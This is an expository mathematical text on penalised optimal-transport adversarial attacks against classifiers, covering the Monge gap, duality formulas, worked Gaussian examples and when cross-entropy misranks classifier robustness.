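An attacker who chooses a plan together with its target ν can face either of two penalties. The first is the expected displacement of the moves the attacker actually makes, which is E[c(X,φ(X))] for a transport map φ. The second is the optimal transport cost C(μ,φ#μ), the smallest expected displacement that would produce the same attacked distribution. Some maps have a large expected displacement but zero optimal transport cost. Even so, the best attack on a given classifier has the same value under both penalties.

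### Swapping two inputs

Suppose μ has half its mass on an input at 0 and half on an input at 1, both with the same label, and the ground cost is distance. The map φ sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Every input moves by 1, so the expected displacement is 1. The push-forward equals μ, so the optimal plan leaves everything in place at a cost of 0. The swap does not change any classifier's error rate. The attacker's penalty is therefore λ if it is based on expected displacement and 0 if it is based on optimal transport cost.

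This works only because the inputs share a label. If the input at 0 has label 1 and the input at 1 has label 2, the swap moves all of μ_1 from 0 to 1 and all of μ_2 from 1 to 0. Since labels cannot change, no plan has a lower transport cost than the swap, so the transport cost is 1, the same as the displacement. A classifier that labeled both inputs correctly before the swap misclassifies both after it.

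The two penalties also differ when a useful attack includes a pointless swap. The four-point attack from earlier leaves the inputs at 1 and 2 in place, and its net gain at λ = 1 is 0.325 under either penalty. If the attacker also swaps those two inputs, the displacement rises from 0.175 to 0.675, and the net gain under the displacement penalty falls to −0.175. The net gain under the transport penalty is still 0.325 because the swap doesn't change the attacked distribution.

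Since every map is also a plan, the displacement is never lower than the transport cost:

C(μ,φ#μ) ≤ E[c(X,φ(X))].

Displacement is the more natural measure of an attacker's effort. Someone who alters a photograph must do the work even if another altered photograph cancels the effect on the distribution. The optimal transport cost compares two distributions regardless of how one became the other, so it is better suited to questions about shifts in the data.

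### The norm and mass penalties

Pinot and colleagues penalise displacement. Their attacker has one map φ_y for each of two labels and maximises R(f,φ#μ) − λΩ(φ), with λ between 0 and 1. The penalty Ω is either the norm penalty or the mass penalty:

Ω_norm(φ) = E[‖X − φ_Y(X)‖],

Ω_mass(φ) = E[1{X ≠ φ_Y(X)}].

The norm penalty is the average distance that inputs move, a penalty that also appears in a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner. The mass penalty is the share of inputs moved, because 1{X ≠ φ_Y(X)} is 1 if the input moves and 0 if it stays. Both are expected displacements, with ground cost ‖x − x'‖ for the norm penalty and 1{x ≠ x'} for the mass penalty.

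Each of these ground costs also has an optimal transport cost. For ‖x − x'‖ it is the Wasserstein distance W_1. For 1{x ≠ x'} it is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region:

TV(μ,ν) = sup |μ(A) − ν(A)| over all regions A.

With several labels, the transport cost is the average of these distances over the labels, weighted by how frequent each label is.

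Total variation is a transport cost because it equals the smallest share of mass that a plan can move. For any plan and any region A, μ(A) − ν(A) is the probability that X is in A minus the probability that X' is. This difference is at most the probability that X is in A and X' is not, which can happen only if the input moves. Every plan therefore moves at least a share μ(A) − ν(A) of the mass. The same argument for the complement of A covers negative differences. A plan reaches this bound if it leaves in place all the mass that μ and ν have in common and moves only the excess. If A is the region where μ has more mass than ν, this plan moves exactly μ(A) − ν(A).

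A map can be optimal for one of these ground costs but not for the other. Suppose four equally likely inputs with the same label are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker moves each one step to the right. Every input moves, so the mass penalty is 1. But the attacked points are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the two distributions differ only at 0 and 4. Their total variation distance is 1/4, achieved by the plan that sends the input at 0 straight to 4 and leaves the others in place. Under the distance cost, this plan costs 4/4 = 1, the same as the attacker's map. No plan has a lower distance cost, because the mean has to rise by 1.

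Pinot and colleagues also forbid moves longer than a radius ε, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. In their proofs, they write this limit into the ground cost, which is ‖x − x'‖ or 1{x ≠ x'} up to distance ε and ∞ beyond it. An optimal plan still exists, but it must stay within the radius, so the optimal transport cost may be higher than W_1 or the total variation distance. In the four-step example with ε = 1, only the input at 3 can reach 4, only the input at 2 can then replace it at 3, and so on. The four single steps are the only permitted plan, so the optimal transport cost for the mass penalty rises from 1/4 to 1.

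### Why the best attacks have the same value

Let V be the penalised risk, and let V_map be the most an attacker can achieve with a map while paying for its displacement:

V = sup { R(f,ν) − λC(μ,ν) } over all ν,

V_map = sup { R(f,φ#μ) − λE[c(X,φ(X))] } over all maps φ.

V_map cannot exceed V because, for any map φ, the distribution ν = φ#μ gives the same error rate, and its transport cost is no higher than the map's displacement.

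The other direction is less obvious, because some distributions ν are out of reach for any map, as in Léonard's example. The proof therefore starts with plans. As before, the attacker can choose ν and the plan together, so

V = sup E[ℓ(f(X'),Y) − λc(X,X')] over all plans that start from μ and preserve labels.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this step for any measurable ground cost that is zero when nothing moves, including costs that can be infinite. No optimal plan needs to exist, because plans with costs arbitrarily close to the infimum are enough.

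Now fix one of these plans and one labelled input (x,y). The plan gives a probability distribution over destinations x', and each destination has a net value to the attacker,

g(x,y,x') = ℓ(f(x'),y) − λc(x,x').

The plan achieves the average of these net values, which cannot exceed their supremum. Choose a small δ > 0, and let φ_y(x) be a destination whose net value is within δ of the supremum. This destination is at most δ worse than the plan's average at (x,y). Doing the same for every input turns the plan into a map, and

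E[g(X,Y,φ_Y(X))] ≥ E[g(X,Y,X')] − δ.

The left-hand side is the map's error rate minus λ times its displacement, so V_map ≥ V − δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, V_map ≥ V, and the two values are equal. Both equal the average of the highest net values,

V = V_map = E[ sup { ℓ(f(x'),Y) − λc(X,x') } over all x' ].

For example, if a coin toss sends an input to a destination worth 0.3 or one worth 0.5, the average is 0.4, while always choosing the better destination gives 0.5. The resulting map generally does not reproduce the plan's attacked distribution ν, but the argument still works because the attacker is free to change ν. Randomising therefore does not help an attacker who faces a penalty, although it can help one with a fixed transport budget.

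If every input has a best destination, δ can be zero, and the map to these destinations is a best attack under both penalties. For the norm penalty, a best destination exists if the scores are continuous and ties count as wrong. The points that the classifier gets wrong for a given label then form a closed set, so one of them is nearest to x, and the attacker only has to compare moving there with staying put. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also conclude that a best destination exists, but for a loss that changes at most in proportion to distance and a penalty that grows with squared distance. A destination far enough away is then always worse than staying put. If some inputs have no best destination, the two values are still equal, but there may be no map that attains them.

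The map must also be measurable, since otherwise its push-forward and expected displacement are undefined. For a finite data set this is automatic, because the attacker makes only finitely many choices. In general, the attacker has to choose destinations for uncountably many inputs, and these choices must form a measurable map. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) handles this by considering all destinations within δ of the best. If the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below its limit along a sequence approaching that point, the pairs of inputs and near-best destinations form a closed set. The set of near-best destinations then depends measurably on the input, as measurable selection theorems require.

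Zhang and colleagues show that V equals the average of the highest net values exactly when a condition they call the interchangeability principle holds. The principle requires the highest net value to be a measurable function of the clean input, and its average to equal the supremum of the average net value over all plans. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, so it is useful mainly because they also connect it to measurable selection and show that it holds in the Wasserstein setting.

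The fixed-radius attacker can move each input up to ε at zero transport cost, but no further. For this attacker, Pydi and Jog show that maps, randomised attacks and nearby distributions all give the same risk as the pointwise attack if the loss is upper semicontinuous. For two labels and the classification error, it is enough that the region where the classifier predicts each label is a Borel set, the standard kind of measurable set. The inputs within ε of such a region may not form a Borel set, but they do form an analytic set, which is a continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends to analytic sets. Pydi and Jog then construct a measurable map that moves exactly those inputs into the region.

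In all these arguments, the attacker chooses after the classifier is fixed. Since V and V_map are equal for every classifier, a defender who wants the lowest penalised risk can use either penalty. But the best destination for an input depends on f, so a map that does as well as a plan against one classifier may do worse than that plan against another. The equality therefore does not extend to an attacker who must commit before seeing the classifier. This case matters for Pinot and colleagues' theorem on equilibria.

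### The Monge gap

The two penalties can still differ for any particular map. Uscidda and Cuturi (2023), in *The Monge Gap*, give this difference its name and define it as

M(φ) = E[c(X,φ(X))] − C(μ,φ#μ).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no plan for moving μ to φ#μ has a lower cost than φ. The gap is 1 for the swap of the inputs at 0 and 1. For the four single steps without a radius, it is 3/4 under the mass cost and 0 under the distance cost.

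If μ consists of n equally weighted inputs x_1, …, x_n with the same label, some one-to-one assignment is a cheapest plan, so

M(φ) = (1/n) Σ c(x_i,φ(x_i)) − min (1/n) Σ c(x_i,φ(x_σ(i))),

where the minimum is over all permutations σ of the destinations. The gap is therefore the most that the attacker could save per input by reassigning destinations. It measures how far the map is from cyclical monotonicity. With several labels, the attacker can only reassign destinations among inputs with the same label.

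Uscidda and Cuturi introduced the gap for a different problem, in which a neural network learns to carry one known distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Their training objective adds a multiple of the gap to a measure of how far φ#μ is from the target. Penalising plain displacement would also discourage movement needed to reach the target, and would pull the map towards leaving every input in place. The gap penalises only waste. An attacker's penalty has to discourage necessary movement too, so the gap alone would not do. Instead, the displacement penalty splits into two parts:

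λE[c(X,φ(X))] = λC(μ,φ#μ) + λM(φ).

An attacker who pays for displacement thus pays the transport penalty plus a surcharge for waste.

This split leads directly to the lower bound that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove. For any map φ, the attacker's net gain is

R(f,φ#μ) − λE[c(X,φ(X))] = R(f,φ#μ) − λC(μ,φ#μ) − λM(φ) ≤ V − λM(φ).

The inequality holds because V is the largest value of the error rate minus the transport penalty, so every map falls short of the best attack by at least λ times its Monge gap. The paper states the result for squared distance and a differentiable loss, but the derivation requires only that V be finite, so it also applies to the norm and mass penalties with the classification error. In the four-point attack with the added swap, the gap is 0.5 and λ is 1, and the shortfall is exactly 0.325 − (−0.175) = 0.5.

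An optimal map has zero shortfall, so its gap must also be zero. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove this directly. Under an optimal map, no input would have a higher net value at another input's destination. When these comparisons are summed for any permutation of the destinations, each destination's loss appears once on each side and cancels. The remaining inequality shows that the permutation does not lower the total transport cost, which is cyclical monotonicity. Unlike Brenier's theorem, this argument does not require μ to have a density, so it covers a finite set of images.

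When the target ν is fixed, a zero gap is enough to make a map optimal. But an attacker also has to choose the right ν, so a zero gap alone does not make an attack good. For example, the map that leaves every input in place has a zero gap for any classifier, because the gap does not depend on the loss.

### An example with two inputs

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary attack has a positive gap. The clean inputs are (−1,1) and (1,−1), the ground cost is squared distance, and λ is 3. The same loss function applies to both inputs, so they count as having the same label. Instead of the classification error, the loss is a smooth surface with two hills, one of height 200 centred at (6,2) and one of height 500 centred at (−6,−2):

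ℓ(x) = 200 exp(−(x_1 − 6)²/64 − (x_2 − 2)²) + 500 exp(−(x_1 + 6)²/64 − (x_2 + 2)²).

Here x_1 and x_2 are the coordinates of x. Both hills are wide horizontally and narrow vertically.

The attack uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each input a short way in the direction that raises its net value fastest. After 8,000 steps, (−1,1) has reached (2.17,1.98), on the lower hill, and (1,−1) has reached (−3.96,−2.00), on the higher one. Each input has climbed the hill on its own side of the horizontal axis, but the two have swapped left and right.

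The squared displacements are

3.17² + 0.98² ≈ 11.0 and 4.96² + 1.00² ≈ 25.6,

with a mean of about 18.3. If the inputs exchange destinations, the squared displacements are

2.96² + 3.00² ≈ 17.8 and 1.17² + 2.98² ≈ 10.2,

with a mean of about 14.0. Only two one-to-one assignments are possible, so 14.0 is the optimal transport cost, and the Monge gap is about 4.3. At λ = 3, the attack must fall short of the best one by at least 3 × 4.3 = 12.9.

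The loss function also lets us calculate the actual shortfall. In the table, the net value is the mean loss minus three times the mean squared displacement.

| Destination of (−1,1) | Destination of (1,−1) | Mean loss | Mean squared displacement | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.17, 1.98), by gradient ascent | (−3.96, −2.00), by gradient ascent | 313.7 | 18.3 | 258.8 |
| (−3.96, −2.00) | (2.17, 1.98) | 313.7 | 14.0 | 271.7 |
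| (−3.96, −2.00) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 468.5 | 21.7 | 403.5 |
| (−4.58, −1.98), the best choice | (−3.96, −2.00), the best choice | 476.5 | 23.7 | 405.5 |

Exchanging the destinations leaves the mean loss unchanged, so the net value rises by exactly λ times the gap, or 12.9. Sending both inputs to the higher hill raises it by about 145, because the extra loss far outweighs the increase in displacement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that, in general, letting several inputs share a destination can gain more than removing the gap, and they use this kind of reassignment in one of their attacks.

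In this example, the shortfall is about 147, and the bound accounts for less than a tenth of it. The exchanged attack has no gap, but its net value is still about 134 below the best. A positive gap means that an attack can be improved without changing the attacked distribution, but most of the possible improvement here comes from choosing a different distribution.

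## The best attack on a fixed classifier

As the comparison of maps and plans showed, the penalised risk is E[h(X,Y)], the clean average of the highest net value that each input can give the attacker:

h(x,y) = sup { ℓ(f(x'),y) − λc(x,x') } over all x'.

This duality formula replaces a search over all distributions with a separate search for each clean input. When the loss is classification error, the attacker finds the misclassified point with the lowest transport cost from a correctly classified input, and moves the input there if λ times that cost is below 1. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

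### The loss as a selling price

Kantorovich duality gives another proof that no attacker can get more than E[h(X,Y)]. In Villani's bakery example, the transport company needs a buying price u and a selling price v with v(x') − u(x) ≤ c(x,x'). If ν is fixed, both prices are unknown. If ν is free, the loss can serve as the selling price. For each label y, take

v(x') = ℓ(f(x'),y)/λ and u(x) = h(x,y)/λ.

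These prices are competitive because h(x,y) is at least ℓ(f(x'),y) − λc(x,x') for every x'. Competitive prices never earn more than the transport cost, so

R(f,ν) − E[h(X,Y)] ≤ λC(μ,ν) for every ν.

Rearranging this gives an upper limit of E[h(X,Y)] on the net gain of any attack.

The four-point example, with λ = 1 and distance as the ground cost, provides a check. The highest net value is 0.8 for the input at 0.2, 0.5 for the input at 0.5, and 0 for the inputs at 1 and 2. The average is 0.325. Moving the inputs at 0.2 and 0.5 to zero achieves this net gain, so no other attack does better.

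The formula also identifies the best attacks. A plan reaches the average of h only if it sends almost all its mass to best destinations. If almost every input has just one best destination, the optimal plan is unique and is a map.

### Who proved the formula

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, wanted to bound expected losses in insurance and finance when the probability model might be wrong. Their theorem limits the transport cost instead of penalising it, but the average of h appears in the resulting formula. Gao and Kleywegt independently proved a very similar theorem in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, which appeared a few days later. Zhang and colleagues later gave a much shorter proof under weaker conditions.

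| Proof | Ground cost | Loss | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous, and 0 only for staying put | upper semicontinuous, with a finite clean average | convex duality on compact spaces, then approximation |
| Gao and Kleywegt | a power of a distance | any measurable loss | construction of a nearly worst distribution |
| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable cost that is 0 for staying put | any measurable loss whose clean average is above −∞ | exchanging the average and the supremum |

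The differences matter for some attacks. The fixed-radius cost assigns zero cost to every move up to ε, which violates Blanchet and Murthy's condition that only staying put has zero cost. Zhang and colleagues do cover this cost. Blanchet and Murthy objected that Gao and Kleywegt's proof seemed to assume that closed balls are compact. This holds for vectors of pixel values but fails for spaces of random paths, which Blanchet and Murthy needed for their insurance models.

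Zhang and colleagues' proof for the penalised problem is only a few lines long because all the difficulty is in the interchangeability principle, which requires h to be measurable.

### When an input is worth moving

For the classification error, let A_y be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when the true label is y. Let c(x,A_y) be the lowest cost of getting from x to that set, or the infimum if there is no lowest. A correctly classified input has a net value of 0 if it stays where it is and 1 − λc(x,A_y) if it takes the cheapest route to an error. No other destination can be better, so

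h(x,y) = max { 0, 1 − λc(x,A_y) }.

An input that is already misclassified has c(x,A_y) = 0 and a net value of 1 without moving, so moving it at a positive cost would only lower that value.

The attacker therefore moves a correctly classified input if c(x,A_y) is below 1/λ and leaves it if the cost is above 1/λ. If the cost is exactly 1/λ, the attacker is indifferent. In the four-point example, this is true of the input at 1 when λ = 1. Leaving it gives an error rate of 0.5 and a transport cost of 0.175, while moving it gives 0.75 and 0.425, so both attacks have a net value of 0.325. Best attacks can therefore have different error rates, although they all give the same penalised risk.

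If no clean input is exactly at the limit, the error rate under the best attack is

P( c(X,A_Y) ≤ 1/λ ), with (X,Y) drawn from μ.

This is the clean probability of an enlarged error region. Blanchet and Murthy use the same fact to calculate an insurer's worst-case probability of ruin. In their model, worst-case shifts in the claims have the same effect as reducing the starting capital. In one numerical example, the worst-case probability of ruin with a capital of 100 equals the original model's probability of ruin with a capital of about 51.

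### How the ground cost sets the reach

The reach is the greatest distance an attacker can move a point to cause an error without the transport penalty exceeding the gain from that error. It depends on both the ground cost and λ.

| Ground cost | Net value of an error at distance r | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| distance | 1 − λr | 1/λ |
| squared distance | 1 − λr² | 1/√λ |
| 1 for any move | 1 − λ | unlimited if λ < 1, none if λ > 1 |
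| 0 up to ε, infinite beyond | 1 if r ≤ ε, otherwise −∞ | ε for every λ |

For distance to the power p, the reach is λ^(−1/p). Squaring the distance lowers the penalty for moves shorter than 1 and raises it for moves longer than 1. The attacker therefore reaches further under squared distance when λ is above 1, and further under plain distance when λ is below 1. This comparison depends on the units, because switching from centimetres to millimetres without adjusting λ changes both reaches.

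Under the fixed charge, every correctly classified input is worth moving if λ is below 1, however far away the nearest error is, and none is worth moving if λ is above 1.

With the fixed-radius cost, every permitted move has zero cost, so λ drops out and the formula gives the pointwise risk for any loss. Choosing the classifier to minimise this risk on a training set is ordinary adversarial training. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) makes the same connection by exchanging the integral over the data with the supremum over perturbations, using a cost that forbids changes of label. The equality requires a limit on the longest move, because a limit on the average move would let an attacker move some inputs less than ε and others more.

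### Two overlapping classes

Suppose the two labels are equally likely. Inputs with label 1 follow N(1,1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and inputs with label 2 follow N(−1,1). The classifier predicts label 1 for inputs above zero and label 2 for inputs below zero, so it misclassifies 15.9% of clean inputs.

Now let the ground cost be distance and λ = 1, so the reach is 1. The attacker moves label-1 inputs between 0 and 1 to zero, and does the same from the other side with label 2. Half of N(1,1) lies below 1, so the error rate rises to 0.500. The transport cost is the average distance moved. By symmetry, it is enough to calculate it for label 1:

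∫ x φ(x − 1) dx from 0 to 1 = 0.184,

where φ is here the standard normal density. The attacker's value is 0.500 − 0.184 = 0.316.

At λ = 2, the reach is 0.5, the error rate is 0.309, and the transport cost is 0.040, so the value is 0.309 − 2 × 0.040 = 0.229. Doubling λ cuts the transport cost by almost four-fifths because the attacker moves fewer inputs and no longer makes the longest moves.

| Ground cost | λ | Reach | Error rate | Transport cost | Attacker's value |
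|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.316 |
| distance | 2 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.229 |
| squared distance | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.127 | 0.373 |
| squared distance | 2 | 0.707 | 0.385 | 0.042 | 0.301 |
| 1 for any move | 0.5 | unlimited | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.579 |
| 1 for any move | 2 | none | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 0 up to 0.5, infinite beyond | any | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.309 |

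The distance cost at λ = 2 and the fixed radius of 0.5 give the same best attack, with the same error rate. The values differ by 0.080, which is the penalty applied under the distance cost but not under the fixed radius. Comparing penalised risks across ground costs can therefore be misleading, since part of the difference may come from the penalty rather than the errors.

For the distance cost, the penalised risk has another interpretation. The quantity max{0, 1 − λr} is the probability that a radius drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/λ is at least r. Averaging over the clean inputs gives

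V = average of the fixed-radius risk over all ε from 0 to 1/λ.

In the example at λ = 1, the fixed-radius error rate rises from 0.159 at ε = 0 to 0.500 at ε = 1, and its average over this range is 0.316. A penalty on squared distance also gives an average over radii, but it weights larger radii more, so the value is higher at the same reach. A penalty on distance summarises a classifier's performance at every radius up to 1/λ, whereas a fixed-radius test measures it at only one. Two classifiers with the same error rate at ε = 1 can therefore have different penalised risks if one starts to fail at much smaller radii.

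The one-dimensional example extends to a straight boundary in higher dimensions if the distance is Euclidean, because the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary and only the coordinate in that direction matters. For a neural network, the boundary has no simple description, and finding c(x,A_y) is a hard optimisation problem.

### Best responses with a penalty and a radius

Pinot and colleagues combine a fixed radius ε with either the norm penalty, which depends on how far the attack moves inputs, or the mass penalty, which depends on the share of inputs it moves. The penalty's weight λ and the radius ε are both between 0 and 1.

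They prove that the attacker moves the same inputs under either penalty: all correctly classified inputs within ε of an error. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves each of these inputs to its projection, the nearest point at which the classifier is wrong. The mass penalty lets the attacker choose any error within ε, because every move incurs the same penalty. Every best attack under the norm penalty is therefore also a best attack under the mass penalty, but not the other way round.

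The threshold rule explains why the two groups of inputs are the same. An error adds 1 to the attacker's gain, while the norm penalty for reaching it is at most λε and the mass penalty is λ, both below 1. The norm penalty can therefore determine where the attacker moves an input, but it never prevents an attack that the radius allows.

In the example with two normal distributions, setting ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 gives an error rate of 0.309 under both penalties, the same as for an attacker with this radius and no penalty. The attack moves 15% of the inputs by an average of 0.27, so the attacker's value is 0.289 under the norm penalty and 0.234 under the mass penalty.

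The norm penalty can prevent an attack only if 1/λ is smaller than ε. At the Euclidean radii that Pinot and colleagues use for CIFAR images, λ would have to exceed 2.5 for ε = 0.4 and 1.25 for ε = 0.8. Their values of λ are lower, so the penalty only removes moves that gain the adversary nothing, which is a much weaker restriction than the phrase "regularised adversary" might suggest.

Pinot and colleagues add that an exact projection may be too hard to compute if the boundary is irregular or the inputs have many dimensions. A practical attacker would accept any point in a small ball around the projection, and the two penalties then often lead to the same attacks.

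### Why ties count as errors

In the example with two normal distributions, the best attack at λ = 1 moves 34% of all inputs to zero, half of them from each label. Predicting either label at zero would be correct for half of these inputs, so counting them all as errors may seem unfair.

Counting ties as wrong does not inflate the penalised risk in this case. The attacker could move label-1 inputs slightly past zero to −δ, and label-2 inputs to +δ. The classifier would then get all of them wrong without any ties, and the transport cost would rise by only 0.34δ. As δ shrinks, the penalised risk approaches 0.316, although no attack would attain that value if ties counted as right.

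The projection in Pinot and colleagues' result needs the same convention. Their classifier is the sign of a continuous function, with labels −1 and 1. If the sign of zero were 1, projecting an input onto the boundary would cause an error for label −1 but not for label 1. The sign of zero is usually defined as 0, so a boundary point matches neither label and the projection causes an error for both.

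The convention for ties can also change the penalised risk. Suppose all clean inputs are exactly ε from the boundary and the attacker has a fixed radius of ε. The risk is 1 if ties count as errors and 0 if they count as correct. The convention can also change the risk under a distance penalty if the scores touch at a point without crossing, because there are then no misclassified points just beyond the tie. If the scores are continuous, counting ties as errors also makes the classification error upper semicontinuous, as Blanchet and Murthy require.

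### Measurability of the pointwise supremum

The average E[h(X,Y)] exists only if h is measurable. For a given label and threshold t, h is above t at the inputs x from which at least one destination x' has a net value above t. This set is the projection onto the first coordinate of the set of pairs (x,x') with net value above t, and the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel.

On a Polish space the projection is an analytic set, as is the set of inputs within ε of an error, so the average is still well defined. Zhang and colleagues show that two properties are enough to exchange the average and the supremum. Projections of the relevant sets must be measurable after μ has been extended in this way, and there must be a measurable way to draw a random near-best destination for each input. The destination can be random because the formula requires only a transport plan, not a map. Both properties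 hold on every Polish space.

The problem does not arise for the classification error if the ground cost is a power of distance, because h then depends on x only through the distance from x to A_y. That distance changes by no more than x moves, so h is continuous however irregular A_y is.

With the fixed-radius cost, h is 1 if A_y contains a point within ε of x and 0 otherwise, which brings back the problem that Pydi and Jog found. Using all inputs whose distance to A_y is at most ε avoids the problem, because these inputs always form a closed set, but it can include inputs that the attacker cannot move into A_y. For example, if A_y is the interval (0, 1], the input −ε is at distance ε from A_y, but every point in A_y is more than ε away from it. In Euclidean space, the inputs at exactly distance ε have zero volume, so including them makes no difference if the clean distribution has a density.

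### Smooth losses

Most attacks on neural networks maximise a smooth loss instead of the classification error, because gradient methods need a slope to follow. This loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. With cross-entropy, the inputs worth moving are no longer sharply separated from the rest.

Take the same two normal distributions, and let the classifier give label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This is the correct probability for these classes, and it leads to the same predictions as before. The cross-entropy for an input with label 1 is log(1 + e^(−2x)). If the ground cost is squared distance and λ = 1, setting the derivative of the net value to zero gives

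x − x' = 1/(1 + e^(2x')).

The right-hand side is the probability of the wrong label at the destination, so every input moves, and the most badly misclassified inputs move furthest. An input at 1 moves by 0.16 and is still classified correctly. An input at −1, which was misclassified from the start, moves by 0.98. Only correctly classified inputs up to 0.5 cross the boundary, so the error rate is 0.309. An attacker who maximised the classification error with the same ground cost and weight would reach 0.500. The weights are not strictly comparable because the two losses have different units, but changing λ does not stop the cross-entropy attacker from moving inputs that are already misclassified.

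Using plain distance as the cost gives a more extreme result. The slope of this cross-entropy approaches 2 in magnitude far to the left but never reaches it, so no input is worth moving if λ is 2 or more. If λ is below 2, the net value grows without limit as the input moves left, and the penalised risk is infinite. Limiting the range of pixel values would keep the risk finite, but each input would then either stay where it is or move to the edge of the range. Blanchet and Murthy similarly note that a loss that grows faster than the ground cost has an infinite worst case for every λ, and they treat this as guidance for choosing the cost.

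For a probabilistic classifier, the smooth loss 1 − f_y(x) is the probability of drawing a wrong label, rather than a substitute for another loss. It never exceeds 1, so its penalised risk is always finite.

### When cross-entropy ranks classifiers the wrong way round

People often use worst-case cross-entropy to decide which of two classifiers is more robust. Le and colleagues ask when a substitute loss gives the same ranking as worst-case classification error. Their attacker has a fixed transport budget and cannot change labels. They prove that the rankings agree for every finite data set, every positive budget and every pair of classifiers only if the loss has the form

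b_y + a × (classification error), with a > 0,

where b_y may depend on the label. Such a loss must be the same for all correct predictions with a given label. Cross-entropy fails this test because it rewards confidence.

The other theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For any positive budget, there are a data set and two classifiers such that the first has a worst-case error of 0 and the second has a worst-case error as close to 1 as desired, yet the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. The same holds for the logistic and hinge losses, among others.

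The cause is that the losses of right and wrong predictions overlap. With ten labels, a classifier can be right while giving the true label a probability only just above 1/10, which makes the cross-entropy almost log 10, or 2.30. It can also be wrong while giving the true label a probability of 1/2, in a tie with one other label. The cross-entropy is then only log 2, or 0.69.

These theorems are about budgets, and not all of their proofs work for penalties. For finite p, the proof of the second theorem uses a single clean input and a budget just large enough to move part of that input's mass to an error. This fails for penalties because a penalised attacker has no reason to split the mass of one input. But a simpler example gives the same reversal for every λ.

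Suppose there are two labels and all inputs have label 1, with 90% of them at a point x_1 and 10% at a point x_2. Classifier F gives both labels a probability of 0.5 at x_1, a tie, which counts as an error, and gives label 1 a probability of 0.999 everywhere else. Classifier G gives label 1 a probability of 0.51 everywhere. The points are far enough apart that λc(x_2,x_1) is at least log 2, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy has no reason to move inputs from x_2 to x_1.

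| Classifier | Penalised cross-entropy | Penalised classification error |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.624 | at least 0.9 |
| G | 0.673 | 0 |

F has lower cross-entropy than G, even though F is wrong on at least 90% of the data and no attack can make G wrong. Putting more of the data at x_1 and moving G's probability closer to 0.5 brings F's error as close to 1 as desired.

The condition for agreement is stricter under a penalty than under a budget. Under a budget, doubling the loss doubles every worst-case loss, so the ranking stays the same. Under a penalty, doubling the loss also makes the penalty for movement smaller relative to the loss, which can change the ranking. Suppose one classifier is right on all clean inputs, each of which is 0.6 from an error, and another is wrong on 30% of inputs, with the rest out of an attack's reach. With distance as the ground cost and λ = 2, their penalised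 errors are 0 and 0.3. If the loss is twice the classification error, the values become 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses. At a fixed λ, the factor a must therefore be 1. Any other positive factor is harmless only if λ changes by the same factor.

A penalty that grows with distance makes no further losses acceptable. If the data points are far enough apart and the classifier's scores are constant in a large region around each one, the penalty outweighs any gain from moving a point to another region. The penalised risk then equals the clean risk, so the argument that Le and colleagues give for clean data rules out every other form of loss.

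Le and colleagues also compare one pretrained CIFAR-10 network with eight others. On the full test set, they identify one of the eight that has both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference network, for W_1, W_2 and W_∞ budgets alike. Complete reversals, where one network has an error of 1 and the other has an error of 0, occur only on single images that they selected for the purpose. The attacks search a finite set of candidate points, so all these figures are lower bounds on the true worst cases. The rankings by accuracy and by cross-entropy therefore do disagree for some real networks, but there is little evidence that the disagreement is large on ordinary data.

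## A penalty compared with a fixed budget

Many papers on distributional attacks give the attacker a transport budget ρ, a fixed upper limit on C(μ,ν), instead of a penalty. The two problems are closely linked because λ is the rate at which a slightly larger budget would raise the error. But that rate depends on the classifier and the data.

### The price of the budget

Let L(ρ) be the highest risk the attacker can cause within the budget:

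L(ρ) = sup R(f,ν) over all ν with C(μ,ν) ≤ ρ.

Zhang and colleagues' duality proof relies on the shape of this function. L never decreases, since a larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does. It is also concave, so each extra unit of budget gains the attacker no more than the one before. Concavity follows from the convexity of the transport cost. Mixing an attack within budget ρ and an attack within budget ρ' in proportions 1 − t and t gives an attack whose transport cost is at most (1 − t)ρ + tρ' and whose risk is the average of the two risks, weighted in the same proportions.

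Now write V(λ) for the penalised risk, to show that it depends on λ. An attacker who has decided to spend ρ should cause as many errors as ρ allows, so

V(λ) = sup { L(ρ) − λρ } over all ρ ≥ 0.

On a graph of L against ρ, this amounts to lowering a straight line of slope λ until it touches the curve. The line touches at the budget that the penalised attacker would choose, and it meets the vertical axis at height V(λ). Because L is concave, these lines determine the whole curve for positive budgets:

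L(ρ) = min { λρ + V(λ) } over all λ ≥ 0, for every ρ > 0.

The minimising λ is the slope of L at ρ. If L has a kink there, any λ between the slopes on either side is a minimiser.

In the earlier example with two normal distributions, with distance as the ground cost, the best attack at λ = 1 has a value of 0.316 and a transport cost of 0.184. The highest error rate within a budget of 0.184 is therefore 0.316 + 0.184 = 0.500. Any other λ gives an upper bound, such as 0.229 + 2 × 0.184 = 0.597 for λ = 2. A defender who knows the penalised risk at a single λ can thus bound the error for every budget.

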